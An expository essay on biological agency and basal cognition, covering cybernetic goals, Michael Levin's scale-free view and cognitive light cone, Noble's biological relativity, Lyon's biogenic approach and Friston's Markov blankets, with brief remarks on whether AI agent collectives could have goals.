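# Agency from Cells to Collectives: Basal Cognition, Its Critics and AI Swarms

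## What a goal, a level and a collective are

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals. Most people attribute it to whole animals, including humans. Some developmental biologists and philosophers now argue that agency comes in degrees and exists at many scales at once, in cells, tissues, organisms and swarms. Much of their evidence comes from basal cognition, the study of sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in living things without brains. Critics reply that cells and tissues only behave as if they had goals, or that the word "agency" now covers so much that it explains nothing.

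The regrowth of a salamander's leg illustrates the disagreement. When an axolotl, an aquatic salamander, loses a leg, the cells at the stump rebuild what is missing and then stop, wherever along the leg the cut was. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University and the best-known advocate of the many-scales view, pointed out in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) that the length of a limb is not a property of single cells. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Intelligence without a brain*, Levin says that no individual cell knows what a finger is but "the collective absolutely does", because it regrows the right number of fingers and stops when the error is close to zero.

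That last step is an inference, and one can reject it. Growth that stops at the right point must depend somehow on the limb's present shape, but it doesn't follow that anything in the stump holds a specification of the finished leg. Each cell might respond only to signals from its neighbours, and those signals might fade as the missing parts fill in. If there was a goal, it could have belonged to the cells, to the tissue they form or to the salamander. There may also have been no goal, in which case the word is a biologist's shorthand for a long chemical explanation.

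### Goals as error correction

Levin and many others use an engineering definition of a goal, taken from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In this sense, a goal is a state that a system reaches or returns to by correcting its own deviations from it. This definition does not imply awareness. The usual diagram is the test-operate-test-exit loop, which the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram introduced in 1960.

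A household thermostat runs the loop with very few parts. Someone turns the dial to 20 °C, which becomes the set point, *s*. The sensor reads the room temperature, *x*, as 17 °C (test), so the error, *s* − *x*, is 3 °C. The thermostat switches on the heater (operate), reads the temperature again (test), and continues until the error is near zero, when it switches the heater off (exit). If an open window cools the room, the error returns and the heater comes back on. The same wiring will work towards 22 °C if someone turns the dial to that temperature.

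A heater on a timer that burns for forty minutes every morning may also leave the room at exactly 20 °C on an ordinary day. On a frosty day it leaves the room cold, because nothing in it responds to the room's temperature. Seeing that a system reaches a certain state is therefore poor evidence that it has a goal; one has to push it off course and see whether it comes back. In the recorded conversation *Cognition all the way down*, Levin told the writer Melanie Challenger that a goal differs from something that merely happens as time passes because the system reaches it despite obstacles.

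*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic statement of this idea. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The 1943 paper reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal guides what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement tends towards no final condition, even though people build clocks for a purpose. An amoeba following a source meets it at a low grade, since it shows no sign of anticipating where the source will go, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be.

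Teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, was distrusted in 1943 because it seemed to require a cause that came later than its effect. A feedback loop avoids this problem because the setting on the dial and the error both exist when the loop acts. The setting is easy to find on a thermostat, but it takes experiments to find out whether a salamander's stump contains anything that does the same job.

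The 1943 scheme also requires purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. This limits how many things count as having goals. Levin's 2019 definition requires a feedback system too, but adds that one can model it as a dynamical system with attractors, which are states that a system settles into from many starting points. A marble in a bowl has an attractor, but Rosenblueth and colleagues would have called the marble passive, and so not purposeful. Someone who kept the attractor and dropped the other conditions would have to say that the marble has a goal.

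### Levels and collectives

Networks of molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues, tissues make up organisms, organisms form groups, and groups of many species form ecosystems. Nobody disputes this arrangement, which Levin compares to a set of nesting dolls. People disagree about whether one level is privileged, meaning that it is the only true place of agency or causation. The common-sense choice is the organism. A strict reductionist would pick the molecules, though Levin complained to Challenger that biologists who call themselves reductionists choose to stop at biochemistry when they could go on down to quantum physics.

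Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a way to sort the levels without first deciding what really has a goal. Their test is whether a thing could keep itself going and reproduce if it were moved to a random place in its normal surroundings. A human gene fails because a cell copies it only as part of a larger stretch of DNA, but many cells pass. A piece of tissue usually dies unless a surgeon connects it to a blood supply, and so do most organs. A whole animal passes, as does a honeybee hive, which beekeepers move routinely. Candidates for goals therefore appear at the level of the cell, mostly disappear at the tissue and the organ, and reappear at the organism and the colony.

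The salamander and many of its cells would pass the test, but its leg would not. However, the test detects self-maintenance, and a system can correct errors without maintaining itself, as every thermostat does. Anyone who defines goals by error correction therefore has little reason to accept the result for the leg.

A group of things at one level may or may not form a single agent at the next. An aggregate is a set of members whose joint behaviour is only the sum of what each does for itself. A collective agent is a group that itself pursues goals. If a building has ten rooms of equal size, each with its own thermostat set to 20 °C, the average temperature stays at 20, and an observer might credit the building with a goal. But if one heater breaks and its room falls to 10 °C, the other nine thermostats do not respond, and the average drops to 19. If the thermostats are instead wired together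 so that each acts on the average of all ten rooms, the nine rooms with working heaters warm to about 21.1 °C after the same failure, and the average returns to 20. No thermostat could measure that average alone, and the nine rooms restore it by leaving the temperature each would have kept by itself. The wiring is a simple case of binding, which is whatever makes separate members work as one larger agent.

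In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) use much the same criterion. Parts form an agent "to the extent that" their integration lets them achieve goals that differ in scale, or in kind of problem, from the parts' own. On this criterion, the step from aggregate to agent is a matter of degree.

Embryos seem to have something like the wired rooms. The cells on each side of an early embryo switch on left-specific or right-specific genes, which later determine where the heart and other organs lie. When experimenters disturb this process, a side may take the wrong identity, but Levin reports that all its cells take the same one, whereas cells acting separately would have produced a speckled mixture. This is good evidence that something couples the cells. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because a row of dominoes also falls together, and no error is corrected when all the cells on a side take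 the wrong identity.

### Agency, cognition and consciousness

A claim about the goals of cells can easily be mistaken for a claim about their feelings, so three terms need separate definitions. *Agency* is the broadest. Levin and Resnik define an agent as any system, alive or not, with the capacity to promote its goals. A thermostat qualifies, at the bottom of the scale, but a chunk of granite does not, because it lacks both persistence (continuing towards a goal despite difficulties) and plasticity (reaching it from different starting points). Other scientists use stricter definitions. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, which would seem to exclude a thermostat, because a householder chose its target.

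*Cognition* is what happens between sensing and acting. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, describes it as the computations that let an agent respond to more than the immediate present, through memory or prediction. A bacterium that compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago has a little cognition, while a simple thermostat has almost none because it keeps no record of past temperatures.

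*Consciousness* is first-person experience. Levin's 2019 paper makes no claims about it beyond a few remarks at the end. Levin and Resnik leave aside the question of how experience arises, and they deny that all matter has some degree of mind. The dispute is about agency and cognition, so one can hold that a salamander's cells jointly pursue the goal of building a limb and that they feel nothing.

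### From Jennings to the intentional stance

Biologists were studying the behaviour of single cells in this spirit more than a century ago. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what happens when grains of dye drift onto *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond creature that anchors itself. It first bends aside. If the grains keep coming, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into its tube, and finally lets go and swims away. The stimulus stays the same, so the cell itself must have changed. Jennings thought that if amoebae were large enough to meet in daily life, people would attribute hunger and desire to them on the same grounds as to a dog.

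Behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable stimuli and responses, soon made such talk disreputable, even about people. In the second half of the twentieth century, cognitive science brought back beliefs and goals, but only for creatures with brains. Pamela Lyon, of the University of Adelaide, set out to remove that limit by starting from what any organism must do to survive. According to Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems*, Lyon coined the field's name, basal cognition, in 2018. In 2021 the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* published two theme issues on the subject.

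Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, write that researchers in the field start from a toolkit of capacities that biologists have already observed in bacteria, rather than from a definition of cognition. The toolkit includes memory, learning, anticipation and valence (treating things as good or bad). The researchers then look for the mechanisms behind these capacities across the tree of life. The paper also reports that some psychologists see no firm evidence that "learning" in a brainless organism resembles what they study under that name. It cites the philosopher Carrie Figdor, who objects that a feedback model may fit both a bacterium and an animal with a brain while leaving out how their behaviours are related.

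Levin and Dennett (2020) took the argument to a wider public in *Cognition all the way down*, an essay published between the naming of the field and the theme issues. The conversation with Challenger later took the same title. Levin and Dennett urged biologists to treat cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas (even if unthinking ones)". They argued that caution about purpose had become a straitjacket, and that engineers had worked with goal-directed mechanisms since the 1940s without any mysticism.

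How literally to take this depends partly on an older idea, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. One could trace the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), which would work in principle but take far too long. One could follow its program (the design stance), but the best machines were already too complex for even their designers to do that. Or one could assume that the machine wants to win, has certain information about the board, and will choose the most rational move (the intentional stance). Dennett held that adopting this last stance is a pragmatic decision, neither right nor wrong in itself, and that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it.

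Thermostats pose a difficulty because one can predict them this way too. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The salamander meets this condition better than the thermostat does. Regrowth from the wrist and regrowth from the shoulder start from different wounds and must build different amounts of tissue, but both end with a complete leg.

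Dennett's stance leaves open whether the goal is in the salamander or in the biologist's method. Bourrat and Barron find the 2020 essay more realist in tone than Dennett's own philosophy would suggest. Levin's later papers do not quite settle the matter. The 2022 paper advises against putting quotation marks around "knows" when the subject is a cell, because the two ways of speaking differ only in how useful they are. But the 2026 paper with Resnik calls the detection of agency observer-dependent and "not objective". Perhaps the fairest reading is that Levin considers a cell's goals as real as a person's, and considers both to be hypotheses that should be judged by what an experimenter can do with them.

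Levin holds the scale-free view that the same account of agency applies at every level and no level is privileged. Lyon also sees continuity from cells to brains, but grounds it in staying alive, while the neuroscientist Karl Friston grounds it in a statistical principle meant to apply to anything that persists. Some critics reserve agency for systems whose parts produce and maintain one another, as a living body's do, and others reserve cognition for animals with nervous systems. These views differ on whether tissues pursue goals, what binds many members into one, whether an insect colony or the whole biosphere qualifies, and whether degrees of collective agency can be measured. The same questions apply to a population of interacting AI agents, which might resemble the ten separate rooms or the ten wired ones.

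## Levin's view that selves exist at every scale

Levin's argument for the scale-free view starts from the fact that animals consist of parts. When a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no single cell does both, so the memory linking the two events belongs to the rat. In the 2022 paper, Levin concluded that every known mind is a collective intelligence. If he is right, a rat is a collective that has goals, so nobody has to prove that collectives can have them, only find out which others do.

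Minds also develop gradually. Everyone begins as an egg cell, which seems to be just chemistry, and Pezzulo and Levin point out in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) that there is no step in embryology at which the chemicals suddenly acquire a mind. Evolution raises the same problem, since it is hard to believe that parents with no cognition had offspring with true cognition. Levin adds that engineers could build any mixture of human and machine, from a patient with a brain implant who might be 95% human to a robot that is steered by cultured brain cells and might be 5% human. Anyone who holds that living things really care about their goals while machines only pretend to must say how many living cells the robot would need before it really cared. They must also say whether fish care, or single cells, or mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside cells whose ancestors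 lived independently.

Levin infers that any sharp line between true cognition and "just physics" would be arbitrary. In Thought Economics' interview *Michael Levin*, he calls a continuum "the null hypothesis", which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a jump. Gradual change can still produce large differences, like that between noon and midnight, or a sharp transition, as when steadily warmed water reaches its boiling point. Levin accepts that minds differ greatly and that there are even "great transitions" in what they can do, but he denies that anyone has shown such a transition to be all-or-nothing, or quick compared with the life of an agent.

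The last step of the argument is that if no definition can sort the cases in advance, how much cognition a system has, and of what kind, is an empirical question. In a 2022 paper, Levin lists three things to look for in what he calls a Self: it pursues goals, it owns memories that combine the experiences of its parts, and it can be rewarded or punished as a unit. All three must occur at a larger scale than any part could manage alone. A Self's material need not stay the same. A caterpillar's brain is drastically rebuilt during metamorphosis, but some of what the caterpillar learned still affects the moth.

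### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares systems as different as a bacterium and a person by the size of the goals they can pursue, a measure that does not depend on having a brain. In 2019 he described this using the *cognitive light cone*, the extent in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. He borrowed the picture from physics, where the light cone of an event contains everything that the event could affect, or that could have affected it, given that nothing travels faster than light. On Levin's diagram, time runs up the page, with memory below the present and anticipation above it, and a single horizontal axis stands for all three dimensions of space. The agent sits in the middle, and a boundary around it encloses the states it can work to bring about or preserve.

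A bacterium's cone is tiny. Its goals concern the sugar just around it, and Pezzulo and Levin give single cells a reach of microns in space and minutes in memory and anticipation. A dog remembers a good deal but plans little, and Levin thinks it can't be made to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans remember across a lifetime, anticipate decades ahead and sometimes act on a planetary scale. A person may buy sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal they will not live to see achieved.

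The cone represents the size of a system's goals, not the range of its senses. Someone can see the Andromeda galaxy, two and a half million light years away, without having any goal that involves it. The two were easy to confuse because the 2019 paper defined the boundary by what a system can measure as well as what it tries to regulate, but Levin stated in 2022 that the distances stand for the size of goals. He called the scheme "semi-quantitative", gave no procedure for calculating a boundary and said that much more work was needed, so the dog's two weeks are an educated guess.

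Cones can also overlap. On this account, a swarm, the animals in it, their organs and their cells each have their own cone, and the goals inside one cone may conflict with those inside another.

### How goals grow

In Levin's account, the smallest goals are those of homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps a quantity such as its salt content within bounds. *Stress*, his term for a system's response to its distance from a set point, drives the process. A thermostat in a cold room has something like it. Low glucose can stress a cell, a limb that is too short can stress the tissue of a salamander, and poverty on another continent can stress a person. Levin thinks the range of things that can stress a system is a good guide to the size of its cone.

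A system that links a sensor directly to an effector can respond only to what is happening now. Extra chemical steps between the two introduce a delay, which can serve as memory. The earliest memories may have been stored traces of the stimulus itself. Slime moulds that learn to cross a salty bridge to reach a reward, for example, store the salt in their bodies, and it guides what they do later. A system that can associate one stimulus with another can also use a signal that is harmless in itself to predict food or danger several steps away. Memory and prediction thus let a system pursue goals beyond the present moment, while better sensors and effectors let it pursue goals farther away in space.

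Levin hypothesises that goals can also grow when stress spreads from one member of a group to the next, which could let a larger feedback loop recruit its parts. His proposed example is an embryonic organ that starts in the wrong place. Its cells send out stress signals, and neighbouring cells become stressed as well because they use the same molecules for their own stress. The neighbours can reduce the signal by moving aside, which lets the organ through. They can do this without information about where the organ belongs. This mechanism would work alongside the electrical connections through which Levin thinks cells join a larger self and from which cancer cells withdraw.

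Most of these goals don't involve moving through physical space, so Levin needed a more general idea of navigation. A *problem space* is the set of all states that a system could be in, with one dimension for each thing that can vary. The activity of two genes defines a space with two dimensions, and that of ten thousand genes defines one with ten thousand. Body shapes form another such space, called morphospace. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) describes the scheme that Levin developed with his frequent co-author Chris Fields, in which a goal is a position in one of these spaces and competence is the ability to reach it from various starting points by reducing the deviation from it. Levin and Fields take the idea from the psychologist William James, who saw intelligence as reaching a fixed end by variable means.

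Levin's favourite example of navigation among genes is the planarian, a flatworm. Barium blocks the channels through which the worm's cells pass potassium, and in water containing barium its head disintegrates. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, having changed the activity of relatively few genes. Planarians do not encounter barium in nature, so evolution is unlikely to have prepared a specific response, and Levin adds that their cells are not replaced fast enough for cells that survived by trial and error to take over. Somehow the cells found a workable combination of gene activity among an enormous number of possible ones. Levin also mentions that they may have treated barium as another case of overexcitation, a stress their ancestors did encounter, and reused an old remedy. That would make the search much shorter, but it would still be generalisation, which he counts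 as a mark of intelligence.

A system sometimes has to move away from its goal in order to reach it. Suppose a dog is pressed against a fence, with food one metre beyond it and a gap in the fence five metres to the left. To reach the food, the dog must first walk to the gap, which is about 5.1 metres from the food. A dog that only reduced its distance would stay at the fence. Levin therefore ranks intelligence roughly by how well a system uses memory and prediction to accept moving temporarily further from its goal. A thermostat cannot let the room grow colder now in order to warm it better later. Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, extend this idea by proposing the measurable efficiency of a system's search as the mark of cognition.

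### The axis of persuadability

Levin proposes finding out where a system lies by trying to change its behaviour and seeing which method works with the least effort. He arranges the methods along an *axis of persuadability* with four representative points.

A mechanical clock is at one end of the continuum. To change what it does, one has to understand its works and alter them. Changing what a thermostat does only requires knowing how to reset the dial, because the device then reaches the new temperature on its own. A dog needs even less instruction. A trainer supplies rewards and punishments, and the dog works out what to change. Human beings are at the other end, because a good argument can change their plans and values. A sentence carries very little energy, and the listener does nearly all the work of turning it into action.

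Levin illustrates the gain with a pigeon that must learn to tell videos of dancing from those of martial arts. An engineer could in principle read the signals from its visual neurons, classify the video, and stimulate other neurons to make the bird walk to the correct button, but this is unlikely to happen in the lifetime of anyone now alive. Training a pigeon to do the task is quite feasible and requires no knowledge of what happens inside its head.

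For Levin, the right description of a system is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. Attributing hopes to a thermostat does not help an electrician repair it. Levin likewise refuses to say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, since thermodynamics already explains what it does. But biologists who treat a learning system as a simple mechanism may spend years working on its wiring when they could have trained it. Levin suspects they have made this mistake with networks of genes that regulate one another. In computer models, such networks show several kinds of learning, including associating one stimulus with another. If real networks do the same, doctors might be able to condition a cell's response with timed pulses of a drug instead of altering its genes.

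Levin and Resnik apply the same standard to regeneration. They cite an experiment in which a stimulus applied during the first 24 hours led to a year and a half of regrowth in a frog's leg. They take so large a result from so little information as a sign that the experimenters had found a good level at which to intervene. But a large result from a small input isn't enough to show that a system is persuadable, since a dropped match can start a forest fire. The regrowth shows persuadability only if the tissue adjusts what it does when something gets in the way. Levin and Resnik agree that only experiments that disturb the tissue can show whether it does.

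### Causes and goals at different levels

Levin denies that any level of organisation is privileged. This could be a claim about causes or about goals, and the arguments for the two are different.

The best-known argument about causes comes from Denis Noble, an Oxford physiologist who built an early mathematical model of the heartbeat in 1960. In *A Theory of Biological Relativity* (2012), Noble argued that biologists have no reason to assume in advance that causation runs only upwards from molecules. The name recalls the principle in physics that no observer's frame of reference is privileged. Noble's main example is a cell that helps set the rhythm of the heart. Its membrane contains ion channels, which are proteins that open and close to let charged atoms through. The resulting currents change the voltage across the cell, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. In a simplified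 form, the equations are

*dn*/*dt* = α(*V*)(1 − *n*) − β(*V*)*n*  and  *C* *dV*/*dt* = −*I*(*V*, *n*),

where *n* is the fraction of channel gates that are open, *V* is the voltage of the cell, α and β are the rates at which gates open and close at that voltage, *C* is the cell's capacity to hold charge, and *I* is the total current. Neither equation can be solved alone. If one holds *V* constant, then α and β become constants too, and *n* settles at α/(α + β) and stays there. Noble did this in a simulation, cutting the feedback from the voltage to the channels, and the rhythm stopped. The proteins were the same as before, but a property of the whole cell had ceased to act on them.

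Noble also argued more generally that equations describing how parts interact have no definite solution without a starting state and boundary conditions, which in an organism depend on the larger system. Biologists must include the whole cell's voltage to explain what the channels do, and Noble's argument depends only on that. A reductionist could reply that the voltage is just a matter of where the charged atoms are, and so is not a new kind of cause, but Noble could accept this.

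None of this gives the cell a goal. A whirlpool also constrains the water in it, but it has no set point and does not restore itself after someone drains the pond. One can therefore accept causes at every level and still think that only animals have goals. Someone who thinks all causation is molecular can also agree that a thermostat has a goal in the cybernetic sense, since the sensor, the setting and the heater all consist of molecules, and the feedback among them is real.

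Levin holds both claims and connects them. In the 2022 paper, he says that a larger agent "deforms the option space" of its parts by changing which actions are easy for them, so that they achieve the larger goal by doing what comes naturally. People do this to themselves when they lock the refrigerator at night and hide the key. At midnight, hungry and lazy, they take the easiest course and go back to bed, as their daytime selves had planned. An observer who looked only at the midnight decision would see someone avoiding effort. Similarly, Levin says, an observer who looks closely enough at any decision will see only physics, whether or not a larger goal shaped the circumstances.

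Levin's claim about goals is weaker than the phrase "selves at every scale" suggests. The 2019 paper says that there is "not necessarily one unique primary level", and that researchers should look for set points at each level. Some levels might have none. In this respect Levin differs from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that, as he reads it, allows only one self in a system. He also differs from Bourrat and Barron, whose self-maintenance test would exclude most tissues before anyone had looked for a set point.

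### What the biology can do without

Levin's laboratory mostly studies the voltages that cells maintain across their membranes, and whether the pattern of these voltages across a tissue stores the shape that the tissue will build. Levin says at the start of the 2022 paper that researchers can explore the hypotheses about electrical networks and evolution without believing in minds everywhere, because that philosophy supports the hypotheses but is not their foundation. Levin and Resnik go a little further and allow that simple homeostasis may be best explained without mentioning agency or intelligence.

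A biologist could therefore keep the set points and the feedback but drop the claim that they are continuous with human thought, the rule that scientists should write "knows" without quotation marks, and any opinion about consciousness. Levin and Resnik think she would miss discoveries as a result. They say that the known properties of genes and proteins are compatible with everything the laboratory has found, but that knowing those properties had not been enough to find it, and that the experiments came from treating tissues as problem-solvers. That is a good reason to let people work this way, but it is weaker as evidence that tissues have minds, because false beliefs can also lead to discoveries. Kepler, for example, found a true law of planetary motion while looking for musical harmonies in the sky. Levin would reply that usefulness is the only standard for such terms, so no further question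 about real minds remains. How convincing his larger view seems depends largely on whether one accepts that reply.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

For a time Levin put even more emphasis on usefulness. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay of March 2025, Levin argued that to call something a "machine" or a "mind" is to propose using certain tools on it, not to state what it is. On this view, an orthopaedic surgeon should treat a body as a mechanical device and a psychotherapist should not, and both can be right. The essay places Levin and Noble in the organicist tradition, which stresses the irreducible creativity of living things, but criticises organicists for denying that machines have the surprising abilities they find in life.

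The *Platonic space* proposal, which Levin set out in the 2025 preprint *Ingressing Minds*, makes the much bolder claim that a structured space of patterns exists independently of the physical world. Levin proposes this space as the source of set points, the targets of growth. Natural selection can explain why a salamander's cells build a salamander's leg. But Levin's group also makes new kinds of organism in the laboratory, and no ancestor of these was selected for their overall form and behaviour. In the talk *patterns of form and behavior beyond emergence*, Levin therefore raises the reasonable question of what else determines the targets, if genes and past environments do not fully account for them.

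Levin bases his model on mathematics. Changing the constants of physics would not change the value of *e*, the base of natural logarithms, and many mathematicians think they discover such facts rather than invent them. Levin suggests that the space containing these facts also contains active patterns, including set points and ways of behaving, which enter the physical world through suitable bodies that he calls interfaces. In the Substack post *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he describes the model as dualist and says that consciousness "goes all the way down". By contrast, his February 2026 paper with Resnik assumes no dualism and does not extend mind to all matter. The joint paper may only record what Levin and Resnik could agree on, but the two texts give different accounts of Levin's current position.

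The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the argument from parts. In 2019 and 2022, Levin argued that larger selves form from smaller ones through shared signals and shared stress. The Substack post says that minds are probably not "bound from subunits", and that a body resembles an ecosystem that hosts many minds. If that is correct, an account of how cells connect explains how a body becomes a suitable host for minds, but no longer explains how smaller minds combine into one.

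Levin plans to measure how much form and function a system delivers beyond the effort that evolution or an engineer put in. A surplus would show that present models leave something out, but not that the missing part comes from outside the physical world, since an incomplete physical model would also produce a surplus. In *Platonic Space* (2025), Levin calls this part of the framework "even more radical" than the idea of minds in all living material. The light cone, the axis of persuadability and the experiments do not depend on it.

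In their February 2026 paper, Levin and Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, revised the light cone. They now call the two-axis diagram a useful approximation of something with many dimensions, including the variety of means available to an agent and the range of other beings it cares about. These dimensions need not increase together, so there is no longer a single ranking of agents from small to large. A honeybee, for example, navigates over a wide area but has little depth in time. They also write that cones can shrink or break up, and that shrinking is sometimes the intelligent response to changed circumstances.

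Pezzulo and Levin apply the cone to machines as well as organisms. They disclose that Astonishing Labs, a company working on bio-inspired AI, sponsors research in Levin's laboratory. They define intelligence as flexible problem-solving, which excludes nothing because of what it is made of. Even sorting programs, which put lists of numbers in order, may qualify if each number acts as a separate agent and the group can work around defective members. A simple loop that steps through a list probably does not qualify, though Pezzulo and Levin want experiments to decide. They also say that organisms and AI systems get their goals differently, because organisms must set and maintain their own to stay alive, whereas people specify the designs of AI systems and choose their training data.

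The paper describes growth of the cone as growth in what a system can predict and control, but a machine can do one without the other. A weather model predicts the state of the whole atmosphere days ahead, further than any dog could, but it doesn't act to bring about one kind of weather rather than another. Its cone therefore contains no weather by the 2022 definition. To draw a machine's cone, one would have to find out which states it acts to restore after a disturbance, as with the salamander.

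## Continuity grounded in life or in free energy

Levin puts the thermostat at the bottom of his scale. Pamela Lyon's account of cognition excludes it because a thermostat lasts just as long whether or not it keeps the room warm, whereas a bacterium starves if it finds no sugar. Lyon holds that cognition exists to prevent outcomes like starvation, so her scale begins with living cells. Karl Friston starts from something more general than a feedback loop, the fact that some things keep a boundary between themselves and their surroundings. His account makes it hard to say where the scale would begin.

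### What cognition does for a living thing

Lyon came to the question from Buddhist philosophy. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Aastha Jain Simes and I interview Pamela Lyon*, she recalls that she needed a Western scientific account of mind to set beside the Buddhist one in her doctoral thesis, and that she found many definitions but none she could use. She came to blame the usual method, in which researchers take human cognition as the model and work down from it. Lyon (2006), in *The biogenic approach to cognition*, called this method *anthropogenic*. In her own *biogenic* approach, researchers start from the facts of biology, ask what cognition does for an organism, and work up to people.

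Biologists already treat other functions this way. With respiration, they followed the evidence down to a chemical reaction that animals share, rather than measuring every creature against human lungs. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, asks why memory should be different, when biologists had found it in bacteria more than forty years earlier. Her plea for an open mind is fair, but the evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker for memory than for respiration. Lyon points to similar signalling mechanisms in bacteria and humans, though the main molecules differ. She also asks whether bacteria have a relative of an enzyme critical to human memory, and says that as far as she knew nobody was looking for one.

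The basal toolkit, which Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing cognition*, put at the centre of the field, includes at least the first seven capacities below, according to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims. Lyon had defined all eight for bacteria in 2015:

| Capacity | What the organism can do |
|---|---|
| Perception | Sense and recognise features of its surroundings that bear on its existence |
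| Valence | Give its surroundings a value, relative to its own present state |
| Behaviour | Adapt by changing its relation to its surroundings or its own interior |
| Memory | Keep information about the recent past and adjust its senses to it |
| Learning | Change what it does in the light of experience, and so respond faster |
| Anticipation | Predict from an early stimulus what will probably come next |
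| Decision-making | Combine information from several sources |
| Communication | Interact profitably with its own kind, which may include starting collective action |

Some of the evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a slow bacterium that hunts in groups. In 1983 the microbiologist Martin Dworkin and colleagues put glass beads on a surface where it was growing. The beads gave off no chemical signal, but the cells migrated to them, crawled all over them and left. Dworkin could only suggest that the beads deformed the surface and that the cells sensed the change.

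Other definitions in the table require very little. Decision-making, for example, requires only that an organism combine signals, which is much less than weighing one course of action against another. The philosopher Fred Adams would not accept any of these capacities as cognition without mental representations of a particular kind.

For Lyon, these capacities are cognitive because of the purpose they serve. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, endorse two definitions of cognition. The first, from the psychologist Sara Shettleworth, covers all the processes by which a creature acquires, stores and uses information from its environment. Under the second, an organism also uses these processes to meet existential needs, the most basic being survival, growth and reproduction. Lyon and Cheng conclude that all life engages in cognition under both definitions.

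The two definitions give different results for some machines. A thermostat that records a week of temperatures and uses them to time its heating acquires, stores and uses information, and only the clause about existential needs excludes it. That clause has some merit, because a reading of 17 °C is an error only if a householder wanted 20 °C, whereas a lack of sugar is bad for a bacterium whatever anyone wants.

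The clause draws on an idea that Lyon takes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called it *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Lyon explains it with an imaginary jetliner that would steer and maintain itself, and would also gather raw materials, make its own parts from them and get rid of parts that had stopped working, all while flying. Every living cell does this, unlike any existing aircraft.

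*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* goes further and identifies cognition with living organisation itself. It predicts that disrupting the connections among cells, or their electrical signalling, should impair an organism's ability to adapt. This prediction is testable, but a biologist who thought of embryos as mere mechanisms would expect the same result.

### Collectives that are not alive

On Lyon's definition, the ten wired thermostats have no more cognition than the ten separate ones, because neither set keeps itself in existence. The same is true of a swarm of robots or a population of AI agents, however well its members coordinate, as long as people supply the electricity and replace the broken machines. These systems could still have goals in the cybernetic sense.

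It is less clear whether the definition covers groups of living things, because it refers to what an organism has, and a bacterial colony may not be enough like an organism. The colonies of *Bacillus subtilis* that Lyon describes come fairly close. When cells at the centre begin to starve, they send an electrical signal to the edge, where cells stop feeding for a while and let nutrients through. Gaia, the idea of the whole biosphere as one self-regulating system, would be a harder case still, because it consists of living things but does not reproduce.

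Lyon won't extend the approach to machines. When an interviewer asked about artificial intelligence, she replied, "I have to stay with the living." In the same conversation, Levin repeated his complaint that organicists "stopped too early". Both say that cognition goes "all the way down", but Lyon means down to the molecules of things that produce themselves.

Her verdict on AI collectives follows from her definition of cognition, not from a discovery that machines lack it. Lyon and Cheng describe basal cognition as a method of finding the simplest living example of a capacity and working up from there. A method that examines only living things can't show what non-living things lack. To overturn the verdict, someone would have to argue that cognition shouldn't be defined by existential needs, or build a collective that makes its own parts.

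### Free energy

Friston's account requires only a boundary, not needs of this kind, and he takes his notion of a boundary from statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term *Markov blanket* for a set of variables that separates two other sets. If we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside by studying the inside.

Take a much simplified bacterium. The outside variable, *e*, is whether there is sugar nearby, which is true half the time. The boundary variable, *o*, is whether a receptor on the membrane is full or empty, and it matches the sugar 90% of the time. The inside variable, *i*, is whether a signalling protein is active, and it matches the receptor 90% of the time. Someone who sees only that the protein is active can put the chance of sugar at 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Someone who sees that the receptor is full puts it at 90%,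 and looking at the protein as well does not change that figure. In symbols,

*p*(*e*, *i* | *o*) = *p*(*e* | *o*) *p*(*i* | *o*).

A real bacterium also acts on the world, using its whip-like flagella to move. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, therefore divides the blanket into *sensory* states, such as the receptor, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active* states, such as the flagella, through which the inside affects the outside.

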